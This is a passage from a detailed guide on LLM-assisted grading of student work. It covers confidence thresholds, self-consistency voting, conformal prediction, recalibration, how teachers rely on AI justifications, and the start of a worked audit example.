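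The direction of the errors also matters. Suppose each criterion is worth one point. If every wrong verdict is a "not met" that should have been "met", totals are half a point too low on average. If mistakes in both directions are equally common, the average total is right, although individual students still gain or lose points.

The effect is greater when an answer has to satisfy every criterion to pass. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) grades AI-written legal research this way, so it chose GPT-5.4 as its judge because its errors were more balanced, although Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with experts slightly more often (kappa 0.726 versus 0.715). GPT-5.4 wrongly failed items about 1.3 times as often as it wrongly passed them, compared with more than three times as often for the stricter Claude and Gemini judges.

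## Using confidence to choose which grades a person checks

Confidence scores save work only if the teacher leaves some verdicts unchecked. The developer sets a threshold, the software accepts every verdict at or above it, and the teacher checks the rest. With a threshold of 90%, the software would accept C2 and C3 of the spoon answer (both 95%) and send C1 (70%) and C4 (60%) to the teacher.

Two figures describe how well this works: coverage (the share of verdicts the software accepts) and the error rate among accepted verdicts. A higher confidence threshold usually lowers both. To measure the error rate, someone has to mark a sample of the accepted verdicts, because nobody checks them otherwise.

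In the study by Cong and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B graded 70.4% of answers correctly. When they set aside the 40% with the lowest combined confidence score, about 90% of the remaining grades were correct. For 1,000 answers, this would mean accepting 600 grades with about 60 errors, instead of all 1,000 with 296 errors. If both figures count the model's own grades, the other 236 or so errors were among the 400 answers set aside, so more than half of those grades were wrong. The combined score probably found so many errors because it drew on human marks as well as the model's own confidence, whereas token probability alone barely improved accuracy.

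Coverage can exaggerate the time saved. If each answer is marked on four criteria and 10% of verdicts fall below the threshold, independently of one another, the teacher has to read the 34% of answers that contain at least one such verdict.

### Where the threshold comes from

A round number such as 80% is a poor choice of confidence threshold. In tests by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, it would have sent only about one verdict in seven to a person, although roughly a quarter of all verdicts were wrong. They advise setting thresholds relative to the scores each model produces.

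Those scores differ a lot between models. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) tested three small models on 2,100 met-or-not-met verdicts. The models graded students' conversations with a Khan Academy chatbot about mathematics problems, and three experts judged each criterion.

| Model | Verdicts correct | AUC | Average confidence, experts unanimous | Average confidence, experts split |
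|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 0.857 | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.2% | 0.757 | 0.824 | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.5% | 0.678 | 0.994 | 0.980 |

A confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept nearly all of Gemini's verdicts and probably reject most of GPT-5.4 nano's, though the two models are about equally accurate. Haiku's AUC is far better than those of the open-weight models in the earlier grading studies, so a model's stated confidence can be quite informative about whether its verdict on a rubric item is correct.

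Burleigh sent the low-confidence verdicts to a larger model, not to a person. The best combination nearly matched the larger model alone (kappa 0.802 against 0.819) at 76% lower cost. With Gemini, which gave only three confidence values, no threshold raised agreement to the larger model's level.

A school can use the distribution of confidence scores to work out how many verdicts a threshold will send to a teacher. To find out how many errors the threshold will let through, the school needs work that people have marked, which should resemble the work the model will grade. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model and accepted only its confident grades. On engineering answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the share of grades accepted from 90% to 45% and raised their agreement with human grades (QWK) from 0.672 to 0.840.

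Their results on school science were less stable. Over three successive batches, agreement on the accepted answers was 0.764, 0.410 and 0.715, while coverage rose slowly from 36% to 48%, so a school that tracked only coverage would have missed the drop in agreement in the second batch.

To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong, a school also needs a marked sample of at least 59 accepted verdicts with no errors. The sample should come from work that the school didn't use to choose the threshold, because the best of many thresholds will look more accurate on the work used to choose it than on new work.

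### SURE: grading each answer twenty times

Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested a procedure called SURE on a programming course for psychology students. Three models (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-20B) graded 46 students' answers to 130 questions, giving each answer 0 to 1 point in steps of 0.25. Each model graded every answer 20 times. The most common score was used as the grade, and the share of the 20 runs that gave that score was used as the certainty. SURE flagged answers with low certainty for a person to regrade.

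The researchers used the first of five assignments to tune the procedure. To make the runs more varied, they shuffled the rubric, told the model to be strict or sloppy, and translated the prompt into five other languages. None of this improved accuracy, and translation reduced it. Pooling the three models' scores worked better, because wrong scores then tended to have clearly lower certainty than right ones.

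They chose thresholds that maximised F1, which counts a missed error and an unnecessary check as equally bad. A school that minds missed errors more would set a higher threshold. They then applied the median of these thresholds, 0.7, to the other four assignments. The table shows the ensemble's results on those four. A grade counts as in range if it lies between the lowest and highest grades that the human scores would give.

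| Assignment | In range, majority vote only | In range, with regrading | Manual time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 91% | 55–58% |
| 3 | 26% | 89% | 44–50% |
| 4 | 54% | 91% | 26–29% |
| 5 | 48% | 85% | 45–46% |

Korthals and colleagues summarise the saving as 40–90% of manual grading time. The top of that range comes mostly from the first assignment, where they had tuned the thresholds. On the other assignments, single models often saved around 80%, but partly because they assigned high confidence to some wrong scores and so flagged too few for a person to check. The ensemble saved 26–58% and was the only one of the original graders to reach human-level accuracy on all four assignments.

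The regrading was also simulated. For each flagged answer, the software randomly picked one of the scores that people had already given it. The same scores define the range, so regrading was almost bound to bring grades into it. A teacher regrading alone might bring fewer grades into the range.

All three models tended to mark too low. Majority voting reduced this problem but didn't remove it, since a vote corrects only the mistakes that a model makes in a minority of runs. If a model marks an answer too low in 14 of 20 runs, the vote gives the low score with a certainty of 0.7, which is just high enough to avoid a check when the threshold is 0.7. On assignment 4, the ensemble's vote put one student 3.2 points below the human range on a ten-point scale. After regrading, no student was more than 0.4 points outside the range on any of the four assignments.

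### Conformal prediction

A threshold leads to one of two outcomes: the software accepts the model's grade or a person checks it. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of grades that contains the human grade at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. On a five-level scale it works like this:

1. A person grades 99 scripts, and the model gives each of the five levels a probability for every script.
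2. For each script, software computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the person's grade. A high figure means that the model considered that grade unlikely.
3. The software sorts the 99 figures from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new script, the software returns every level whose figure is 0.85 or less, which means every level with a probability of at least 0.15.

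Here are three invented scripts with the probabilities for each level.

| Script | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 4 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 2, 3, 4 or 5 |

A school might accept the grade for script A and send the other two to a teacher.

If the new script comes from the same pool as the 99, its figure is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th of the original figures, in which case the set includes the human grade. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

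In *Beyond the Score*, Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025) applied this method to three sets of essays, using fine-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and a target of 90%. These are the results for the two models they tested on all three sets.

| Essays | Levels | Model | Sets containing the human grade | Average levels in a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 11 | Llama 3 8B | 91% | 2.81 |
| ASAP | 11 | Qwen 2.5 3B | 91% | 3.51 |
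| TOEFL11 | 3 | Llama 3 8B | 89% | 1.29 |
| TOEFL11 | 3 | Qwen 2.5 3B | 89% | 1.32 |
| Cambridge FCE | 3 | Llama 3 8B | 88% | 1.74 |
| Cambridge FCE | 3 | Qwen 2.5 3B | 95% | 2.30 |

The rate missed the target by more than one point on the Cambridge essays, although Karim and colleagues write that it was within one point on every set. The 88% could easily be chance with only 373 test essays, and the 95% is above the target, which is the safer error. The 2.30 matters more, because it shows that Qwen reached the target only by returning most of the scale most of the time. A model that couldn't grade essays at all could reach 90% in the same way, and Qwen's agreement with human grades on those essays was very poor (QWK 0.16).

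The guarantee assumes that the new scripts are exchangeable with the graded ones, as if scripts had been assigned to the two groups at random. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a new essay topic or a different group of candidates breaks this assumption. An exam board that sets new questions every year would need newly graded scripts each time.

Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average over all scripts. Suppose 80% of candidates are native speakers, whose sets contain the human grade 95% of the time, and the rate for the other 20% is only 70%. The average is still 90%, but the second group's sets miss the human grade 30% of the time, three times the rate the guarantee seems to allow. A school could calibrate each group separately if it has enough graded scripts from each.

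The averaging also matters when choosing which grades to check. Suppose 60 of 100 scripts get a single grade, and 51 of those grades are right. The other 40 scripts get wider sets of grades, and 39 of those sets contain the human grade. The overall rate is again 90%, but if the school accepts the single grades unchecked, 15% of them will be wrong.

### Recalibration changes the figures but not their order

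Recalibration maps stated confidence to observed accuracy. The simplest version is a lookup table. If verdicts at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, the software replaces 95% with 80%. With few marked answers, it is safer to fit a smooth curve with one or two adjustable numbers. Temperature scaling uses one number, *T*, and raises the odds of being right to the power 1/*T*. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so with *T* = 2 the odds become √19 to 1, or about 4.4 to 1, which is a confidence of 81%. Platt scaling adds a second number that can shift all the scores up or down.

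The best *T* depends on the student work being graded. Raikote and colleagues got the best results with 1.82 for engineering answers and 1.17 for school science, both of which lower confidence. For a data-mining course, where the model had been underconfident, the best value was 0.34, which raises it.

These recalibration maps are normally strictly increasing, so they keep verdicts in the same order of confidence. AUC depends only on that order, so it can't change. The invented grader got 54 of 60 verdicts right at 0.99 confidence and 20 of 40 right at 0.95. Recalibration replaces 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.95 with 0.50. Calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.23 to 0, while AUC remains 0.75. A teacher with time to check 40 verdicts would still check the 40 with the lower confidence and find the same 20 errors.

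Recalibration is useful because it lets a teacher treat confidence scores as probabilities. If missing an error is ten times as bad as having to do a check, and checking always corrects the error, then the teacher should check every verdict with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. That means checking verdicts with confidence scores below 90%, but this threshold is only right if verdicts scored at 90% are correct 90% of the time.

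Recalibration can improve the ranking if the developer fits a separate calibration map for each criterion. A 90% confidence score on C4 may then end up below an 85% on C2, which changes the order in which a teacher checks verdicts from the two criteria.

### Whether a map works on other tasks

Since local marking is expensive, a developer might want to reuse a map from another subject. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested this with 13 LLM judges on eight tasks, including mathematics, summaries and code. The judges stated the probability that an answer was right. The researchers fitted maps on one task, applied them to another and checked whether the Brier score improved. For comparison, they fitted maps on 16 marked answers from the new task. The table covers the main group of eight small judges, and a negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

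| Map | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Recalibrating on sixteen local answers therefore worked better than recalibrating on a larger sample from elsewhere. But these judges were so overconfident that almost any reduction in confidence would have helped. Their average Brier score before recalibration was 0.414, while stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Temperature scaling fitted to the outside sample lowered the average to 0.267, still worse than always stating 50%. Fitting it to the local answers lowered the average to 0.243, which is only slightly better than always stating 50%.

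Borrowed maps helped stronger judges less. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, borrowed Platt scaling made 55% of cases worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 local answers improved the score by the same amount. None of the tasks involved student work, and each had only 40 items, so the exact figures may not apply to grading.

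A developer can't reliably tell whether a map will transfer by comparing the judge's accuracy on the two tasks. Afrin and Shihab found only a weak correlation between the difference in accuracy and the effect of Platt scaling (0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero), and the correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model had written the answers. They also prove that the accuracy gap alone can't show whether a map will transfer. Suppose half the answers are right on each of two tasks, and the judge states 75% confidence for half of them and 25% for the rest. On the first task these figures are accurate. On the second, the answers given 75% are right 25% of the time and those given 25% are right 75% of the time, so every figure is off by 50 points although the accuracy gap is zero.

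Changing the calibration map without adjusting the threshold can also leave a person with many more grades to check. With the acceptance threshold fixed at 50% confidence, a Platt map fitted on other tasks cut the share of grades accepted without a check from 74% to 37%.

### Mistakes the model makes every time

If a model misreads an answer the same way on every run, a threshold on agreement between runs will flag that answer only if it flags every answer.

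Such errors are common. In the tests by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, about a quarter of the verdicts were wrong but only about a tenth of the votes were split, so at least half of the errors must have been unanimous.

Chen and Wan (2024) measured this more directly in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*. They had GPT-4o grade physics explanations five times on three yes-or-no rubric items, and counted a grade as a likely error if it differed from both human graders' grades. Reviewing the 10–15% of responses with the most varied grades caught about 40% of the likely errors and left the rest among the accepted grades. Their threshold accepted four-to-one votes as well as unanimous ones. A stricter threshold would have caught more errors, but not those on which all five grades agreed.

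A better model's mistakes may be harder to detect from its confidence. When Korthals and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, its scores hardly varied between runs. Majority voting alone put 78% of course grades in the human range, and having people regrade the few flagged answers raised this only to 87%. They then pooled GPT-5 with two much weaker models. Majority voting alone now put only 24% of grades in range, but the disagreements between models exposed many of GPT-5's confident mistakes, and regrading raised the figure to 96%. This took much more human work, and the time saved fell from 93% to about 40%.

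Adding models doesn't help when errors come from something all the models receive, such as the rubric. One question in the programming course had a criterion requiring students to "explicitly" mention division by zero. In earlier work, GPT-4o had often penalised students who wrote that you cannot divide by 0, and 45% of the scores on that question were wrong. After the researchers changed the criterion to accept any explanation that you cannot divide by zero, 14% of the scores from their new automated graders were wrong. Some of the drop may be due to the newer models, but a grader that applies the original wording literally would repeat the mistake on every run.

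To find errors like this, a teacher has to mark a random sample of the verdicts the software accepted, including the unanimous ones. The sample should cover every criterion, because a consistent mistake may affect only one. Once the teacher finds one example, the rest are often easy to find, since the model will have made the same mistake on every similar answer.

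## What reviewers do with justifications and confidence scores

Every procedure for selecting verdicts to check ends with a person reviewing them. SURE simulated regrading using scores from people who were marking the answers themselves. But a reviewer who opens a flagged verdict usually also sees the model's quotation, reason and confidence score, which may make a mistake easier to notice or make the verdict look settled.

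### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. The same reviewer can do both. Suppose a model returns 100 yes-or-no verdicts, 80 of them correct, and two teachers review them.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Teacher B | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

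Both teachers accept 80% of the output and might report equal trust in the model on a questionnaire. But A corrects every mistake, while B accepts right and wrong verdicts at the same rate and ends up with 32 errors, more than the model made. Average trust doesn't measure overreliance or underreliance, because it doesn't depend on which verdicts the reviewer accepted.

A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

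(share of verdicts that are wrong × share of those caught) > (share that are right × share of those overturned)

When 90% of verdicts are right, a reviewer who catches half the errors still makes the marking worse if they also overturn more than 5.6% of the right verdicts. If half the verdicts were wrong, the same reviewer could overturn almost half the right ones and still improve the marking. This is another reason to send reviewers mainly the doubtful verdicts.

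Many studies of AI-assisted marking report figures that can't be used in this formula. In a trial of the FeedbackWriter tool, teaching assistants agreed with about 88% of the AI's judgements and edited the rest, according to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*. This acceptance rate doesn't show whether the 12% they edited were the ones that needed editing. In a study of *CoGrader* (2025), a system for grading project reports, instructors rated the model's initial grading an average of 5.92 for efficiency and 4.91 for reliability, presumably out of 7, but these ratings don't measure how many errors the instructors caught.

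A high helpfulness rating can even be a sign that people are relying on bad advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which people classified samples with help from an AI that gave biased advice. Those who followed the bad advice more freely also tended to find the AI more helpful (correlation of 0.43).

### Explanations and sources in question answering

The most carefully controlled evidence on explanations comes from a study of factual questions, not marking. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read an LLM's answer with an explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The models' token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUC about 0.75 to 0.78). People who read the models' ordinary explanations did much worse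 (AUC 0.59 to 0.60), so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the probabilities.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Readers were most confident after long explanations (medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident after short ones, and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

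Readers were less confident in an answer when the wording was "I am not sure". The researchers then simulated matched wording by keeping only the trials in which the wording (not sure, somewhat sure or sure) agreed with the model's computed confidence. In those trials, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help to readers who can't find a better one. Science teachers usually can, so the lack of improvement in accuracy may not carry over to marking.

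Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured acceptance directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people hard questions with two possible answers and showed them an AI answer to each, which was right half the time. Some AI answers came with an explanation, some with links to three web sources, some with both, and some with neither. The last column below averages people's accuracy over the right and wrong AI answers.

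| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, which reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. Overall accuracy rose slightly because the drop in underreliance was larger. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that 10-point drop. Accuracy was low throughout because the study used questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot.

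Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked also spent about twice as long on the task. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with 73% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 83% when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it contradicted itself. So explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers only when they were consistent. But the researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, and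 with only three such questions, something else about them could explain the difference.

A quotation in an evidence map is more like the sources in Kim and colleagues' study than the explanations, because the reviewer can check it against something the model didn't write. But unlike those sources, which linked to new information, a quotation points back to work the reviewer already has. Adding a paragraph of justification to each quotation may also remove some of the benefit, as happened in the study when sources came with an explanation.

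### Experiments with teachers

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a marking experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an algorithm, and a checklist showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. Some teachers saw four correct parts, which made the fair mark 8, and others saw one, which made it 2. The teachers then entered their own mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away from the fair mark. These are the average distances from the fair mark.

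| Suggested mark | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The label made a significant difference only when the mark was too harsh. Goulas and colleagues put that difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds. The raw difference is 0.2 points, or 14%. Goulas and colleagues emphasise the harsh case, but the teachers ended up further from the fair mark in the lenient case under both labels. Perhaps they disliked giving anyone 2 out of 10.

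For a structured grader, the size of all four distances matters more than the effect of the label. The teachers had five correct verdicts and only had to count them, yet their marks were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the total those verdicts gave. Some of this was probably anchoring on the suggested 5, but we can't tell how much from this experiment because no group marked without a suggestion. To measure anchoring, researchers would need to give the same work to three groups of teachers, with a suggested mark of 5 for one group, 8 for another and none for the third. For example, if the average final mark were 6.4 after a 5 and 7.6 after an 8, each extra point in the suggestion would have moved the final mark by 0.4 points on average.

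Teachers' opinions of the algorithm poorly predicted how they treated its marks. They rated its ability below the colleague's in both cases, yet corrected its harsh mark less. The paper attributes the effect mainly to perceived ability and in one place says that the AI label raised perceived ability, which is hard to reconcile with those ratings.

LLM graders that demand evidence may often mark too harshly. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested six recent model configurations on about 28 university exams. With a prompt that required explicit evidence and complete justification, the models sometimes marked too harshly. A second prompt, which gave more credit for partly correct reasoning, reduced the average error in exam totals for all six, for example from 16.0 to 11.3 points with ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking. If structured prompts often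 make marking too harsh, they will tend to produce the kind of mistake that teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study corrected less when it came from an algorithm.

Only one of these experiments showed teachers a confidence score. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) had ten trainee and five experienced teachers mark 50 essays by learners of English in China. The teachers then saw an AI's scores, confidence and explanations, and could revise their marks. The table shows agreement with the reference scores (QWK). The AI alone reached 0.73.

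| Markers | Before seeing the AI's output | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The trainees improved a lot but would have done better by copying the AI's scores. The experienced teachers finished slightly above the AI, though their improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). The published p-values are consistent with a test that treats the before and after marks as coming from different people. Comparing each teacher's marks with their own earlier ones would have been more sensitive, so the improvement may be real.

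It's unclear what produced the improvement, because no group reviewed the essays a second time without the AI's output, and the scores, confidence and explanations appeared together. The experienced teachers rated the confidence scores the most helpful part, at 4.8 out of 5, but for the reasons above, a helpfulness rating is weak evidence. The essays where the AI had low confidence provide better evidence. On those, both groups agreed with the reference scores more than the AI's detailed grader did (0.68 and 0.57, against 0.55), which supports sending such essays to people.

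Two other experiments varied the form of the justification. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?*, highlighted the words that a small language model weighted most heavily, and tested the highlights on ten graders. They concluded that highlighting could help people mark, but that it was still unclear how graders would use it. A later study by Li, Shan and colleagues compared highlighted words with written explanations and with no AI help. According to Claire Labs' *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices*, written explanations improved educators' feedback, and the educators much preferred them, but the accuracy of their grades didn't improve significantly.

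*When LLMs Help* (2026), a case study of a university course on proofs, reports a similar result. The teaching assistants disagreed substantially with the LLM about grades but still found its feedback useful for work with major errors. An AI justification may therefore be more useful for writing comments than for deciding whether a verdict is right.

Where studies do find higher accuracy, it may be because the AI was usually right. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required. The teachers followed suggestions from a model that was 95% accurate, and their own accuracy rose. Even uncritical acceptance of such a model would usually raise accuracy, so the result is weak evidence that teachers caught the errors in the other 5%.

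None of these results shows what a reason adds when the suggested grade is wrong. The registered experiment *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* is better suited to testing this. Teachers grade short pieces of work with no AI input, with a suggested grade, or with the same grade plus some context and a one-sentence rationale. If some of the suggested grades are wrong, comparing the last two groups would show whether the rationale helps teachers notice the errors. *Teacher Biases and AI*, another registered experiment, gives some teachers a deliberately harsh assistant, so it could test whether harsh guidance leads to harsher marks.

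### What an evidence map can do for a careful reviewer

Quotations save the most time on long work. A teacher who reads 240 words a minute takes more than eight minutes to read a 2,000-word essay, but less than two to read four quotations, each with about 100 words of surrounding text. In a fixed amount of time, the teacher can check several times as many essays and may catch more errors in total, even if each check is less thorough. Checking quotations works only for verdicts that a passage can support, and the teacher depends on the model's choice of passage.

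The map can also help reviewers spot mistakes they couldn't see from a mark alone, such as a "met" beside a quotation that contradicts it. It may help them understand the rubric too, as teaching assistants in the FeedbackWriter trial said its highlighted examples did. But it doesn't help reviewers catch a wrong verdict when the quotation seems to support it.

### Reasons that a student can contest

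A stated reason gives students something specific to dispute, whereas a student who receives only 7/10 can just say that it seems low. If C1 is marked "not met" because of "The wood keeps its warmth", the student can reply that the sentence describes how the wood feels, and that the question had already given the temperatures as equal. This is a substantial advantage even if the stated reason isn't what led the model to its verdict. If the school treats that reason as the justification for the mark, showing that it is bad should be enough to reopen the verdict.

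The school has to make that commitment, though. Otherwise a reviewer can answer a successful objection by asking the model for another reason, and the student will have to start again. Whoever hears the appeal may also anchor on the original verdict, so it would be better for them to mark the disputed criterion before reading the model's reason and the student's reply.

Appeals can't replace checking, because students whose marks are too high have no reason to complain, and some whose marks are too low won't realise it or won't want to challenge a teacher. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), some students said they were happy to use an AI grader for practice but wanted a person to verify real grades. Staff on their course already verified exam grades, which may have influenced their answers.

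### Ways of showing the output

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have the reviewer mark the work before seeing the LLM's output. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) presents a document evaluation tool that requires this. The tool then shows both assessments side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, it also supplies a justification, excerpts from the document and the relevant guideline. The published demonstration simulates the review of one research paper and doesn't test whether reviewers make fewer mistakes.

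When reviewers mark first, the AI saves them little time. Zhang, Lu and Zhu suggest that the excerpts let reviewers verify claims without redoing the whole evaluation, but reviewers who mark first have already done a whole evaluation of their own, so the AI works as a second marker. A school could save more time by requiring a first mark only on flagged criteria or a random sample of work.

The essay-scoring experiment used this order for everyone, so it can't show whether the order helped. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied when people could use an LLM (early, late, throughout or not at all) and whether they had enough time for the task. A similar experiment with markers would show whether marking first is still worthwhile when they are short of time.

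A second option is to show reviewers the evidence without the model's verdict, as under the strictest version of the grade ban. Reviewers then have to form their own view, although the model's choice of passage can still influence it. The closest test of this in marking is the highlighting experiment by Zeng and colleagues, but it highlighted words rather than passages matched to criteria.

The display could instead give arguments for and against each verdict, as the University of Zurich's prompt does. Hsiao's experiment improved calibration by making a model argue both sides, but it did not test the effect on readers. The results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers might take the longer argument to be the stronger one. Limiting each side to one sentence would reduce this risk. None of the marking experiments above tested this format, so we do not know whether it helps reviewers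 catch errors.

Software can use confidence scores without showing them to reviewers. If it puts the least certain verdicts at the top of the queue and hides the figures, a high figure can't discourage the reviewer from looking closely, but the reviewer may give every verdict equal attention. Showing bands such as "low", "medium" and "high" is a compromise. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that readers can use three levels of wording, but it relied on computed confidence and wasn't about marking.

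Bands also need sensible boundaries. If confidence scores cluster near the top of the scale, as Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found, a "high" band starting at 80% would include nearly all of them. Bands would be more informative if they were based on marked work and each was labelled with its error rate, such as "about 1 in 4 of these is wrong".

An even simpler measure is to warn reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. In one of the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of those who received such a warning reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong didn't differ significantly (24.4% and 20.5%). People who expect errors may also be more willing to report seeing them, so these figures don't measure how many errors the participants caught.

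### Thirty seconds with the spoon answer

Suppose a reviewer has thirty seconds for the spoon answer and sees the full table of verdicts, quotations and confidence figures. The reviewer can settle C2 and C3 in a few seconds each by reading the quotations "Metal is a better conductor" and "it takes heat from your hand quicker". That leaves about twenty seconds for C1 (not met, 70%) and C4 (partly met, 60%).

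C4 has the lower confidence score, but a mistake there changes the total by half a point, while a mistake on C1 changes it by a whole point. If the scores are calibrated, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points on C4 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points on C1, so reviewers should check C1 first. A display that sorts by confidence alone wrongly puts C4 first.

On C1, the reviewer reads "not met" and then "The wood keeps its warmth." With the verdict already in mind, the reviewer can easily read the sentence as the misconception and move on. Disagreeing takes longer, because the reviewer has to recall the question and think of another way to read the sentence, so the quickest response is also the harshest. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that time pressure strengthened the influence of an AI's predictions on people's judgements. More experienced people relied on the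 AI less, which the paper warns may also lead them to ignore good advice.

Each display would present C1 differently.

| Display | What the reviewer sees for C1 |
|---|---|
| Full output | Not met. "The wood keeps its warmth." 70% |
| Evidence only | "The wood keeps its warmth." |
| For and against | For: the question gives the temperatures as equal, and the student doesn't deny it. Against: the last sentence may mean that the wood is warmer. |
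| Confidence as a band | Not met. "The wood keeps its warmth." Check this verdict. |

Only the for-and-against version mentions the question, which is what the reviewer most needs to remember. But the answer is only 18 words long, so the reviewer could also mark it first. Reading it takes about five seconds and noting four verdicts takes perhaps ten, which leaves fifteen seconds for any criterion where the reviewer and the model disagree.

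In thirty seconds, a reviewer can read about 120 words of a 2,000-word essay, so they would see the quotations and almost nothing else, whatever the display. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for LLMs, found that the literature often invokes human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. A school should also specify how much time reviewers have. If it allows thirty seconds per essay, it should tell students that a person checked the quotations rather than marked the essay.

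## Auditing a structured grader: a worked example

A school can test much of this before it relies on a structured grader. The audit below has five steps, and an example with invented figures shows what each step can find. In the example, 200 students each wrote a one-page answer to a science question. The rubric has five criteria, each met or not met, so the model gives 1,000 verdicts. Two teachers independently marked every answer on the same criteria, without seeing the model's output, and then settled their disagreements. A model's verdict counts as right if it matches the one the teachers agreed on.

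Marking 1,000 verdicts by hand is slow, but using a stronger model's answers in place of human marks can lead to false conclusions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that statistical tests on uncorrected LLM scores often show differences that don't exist, even when the scores agree closely with people's. On five-point ratings, the risk was highest when agreement (QWK) was between 0.80 and 0.90, presumably because less random noise makes a small systematic bias easier to mistake for a real effect. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it. A school that can't mark every script should mark a random sample and use it to correct the model's bias.

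### Step 1: compare the prompts on the same scripts

The plain prompt requires five verdicts and an overall mark. The structured prompt requires the same five verdicts, each with a quotation and a stated confidence, and bans the overall mark. The model and the rubric text stay the same. The plain prompt produces 810 correct verdicts and the structured prompt produces 820.

| | Structured prompt right | Structured prompt wrong |
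|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt right | 760 | 50 |
| Plain prompt wrong | 60 | 130 |

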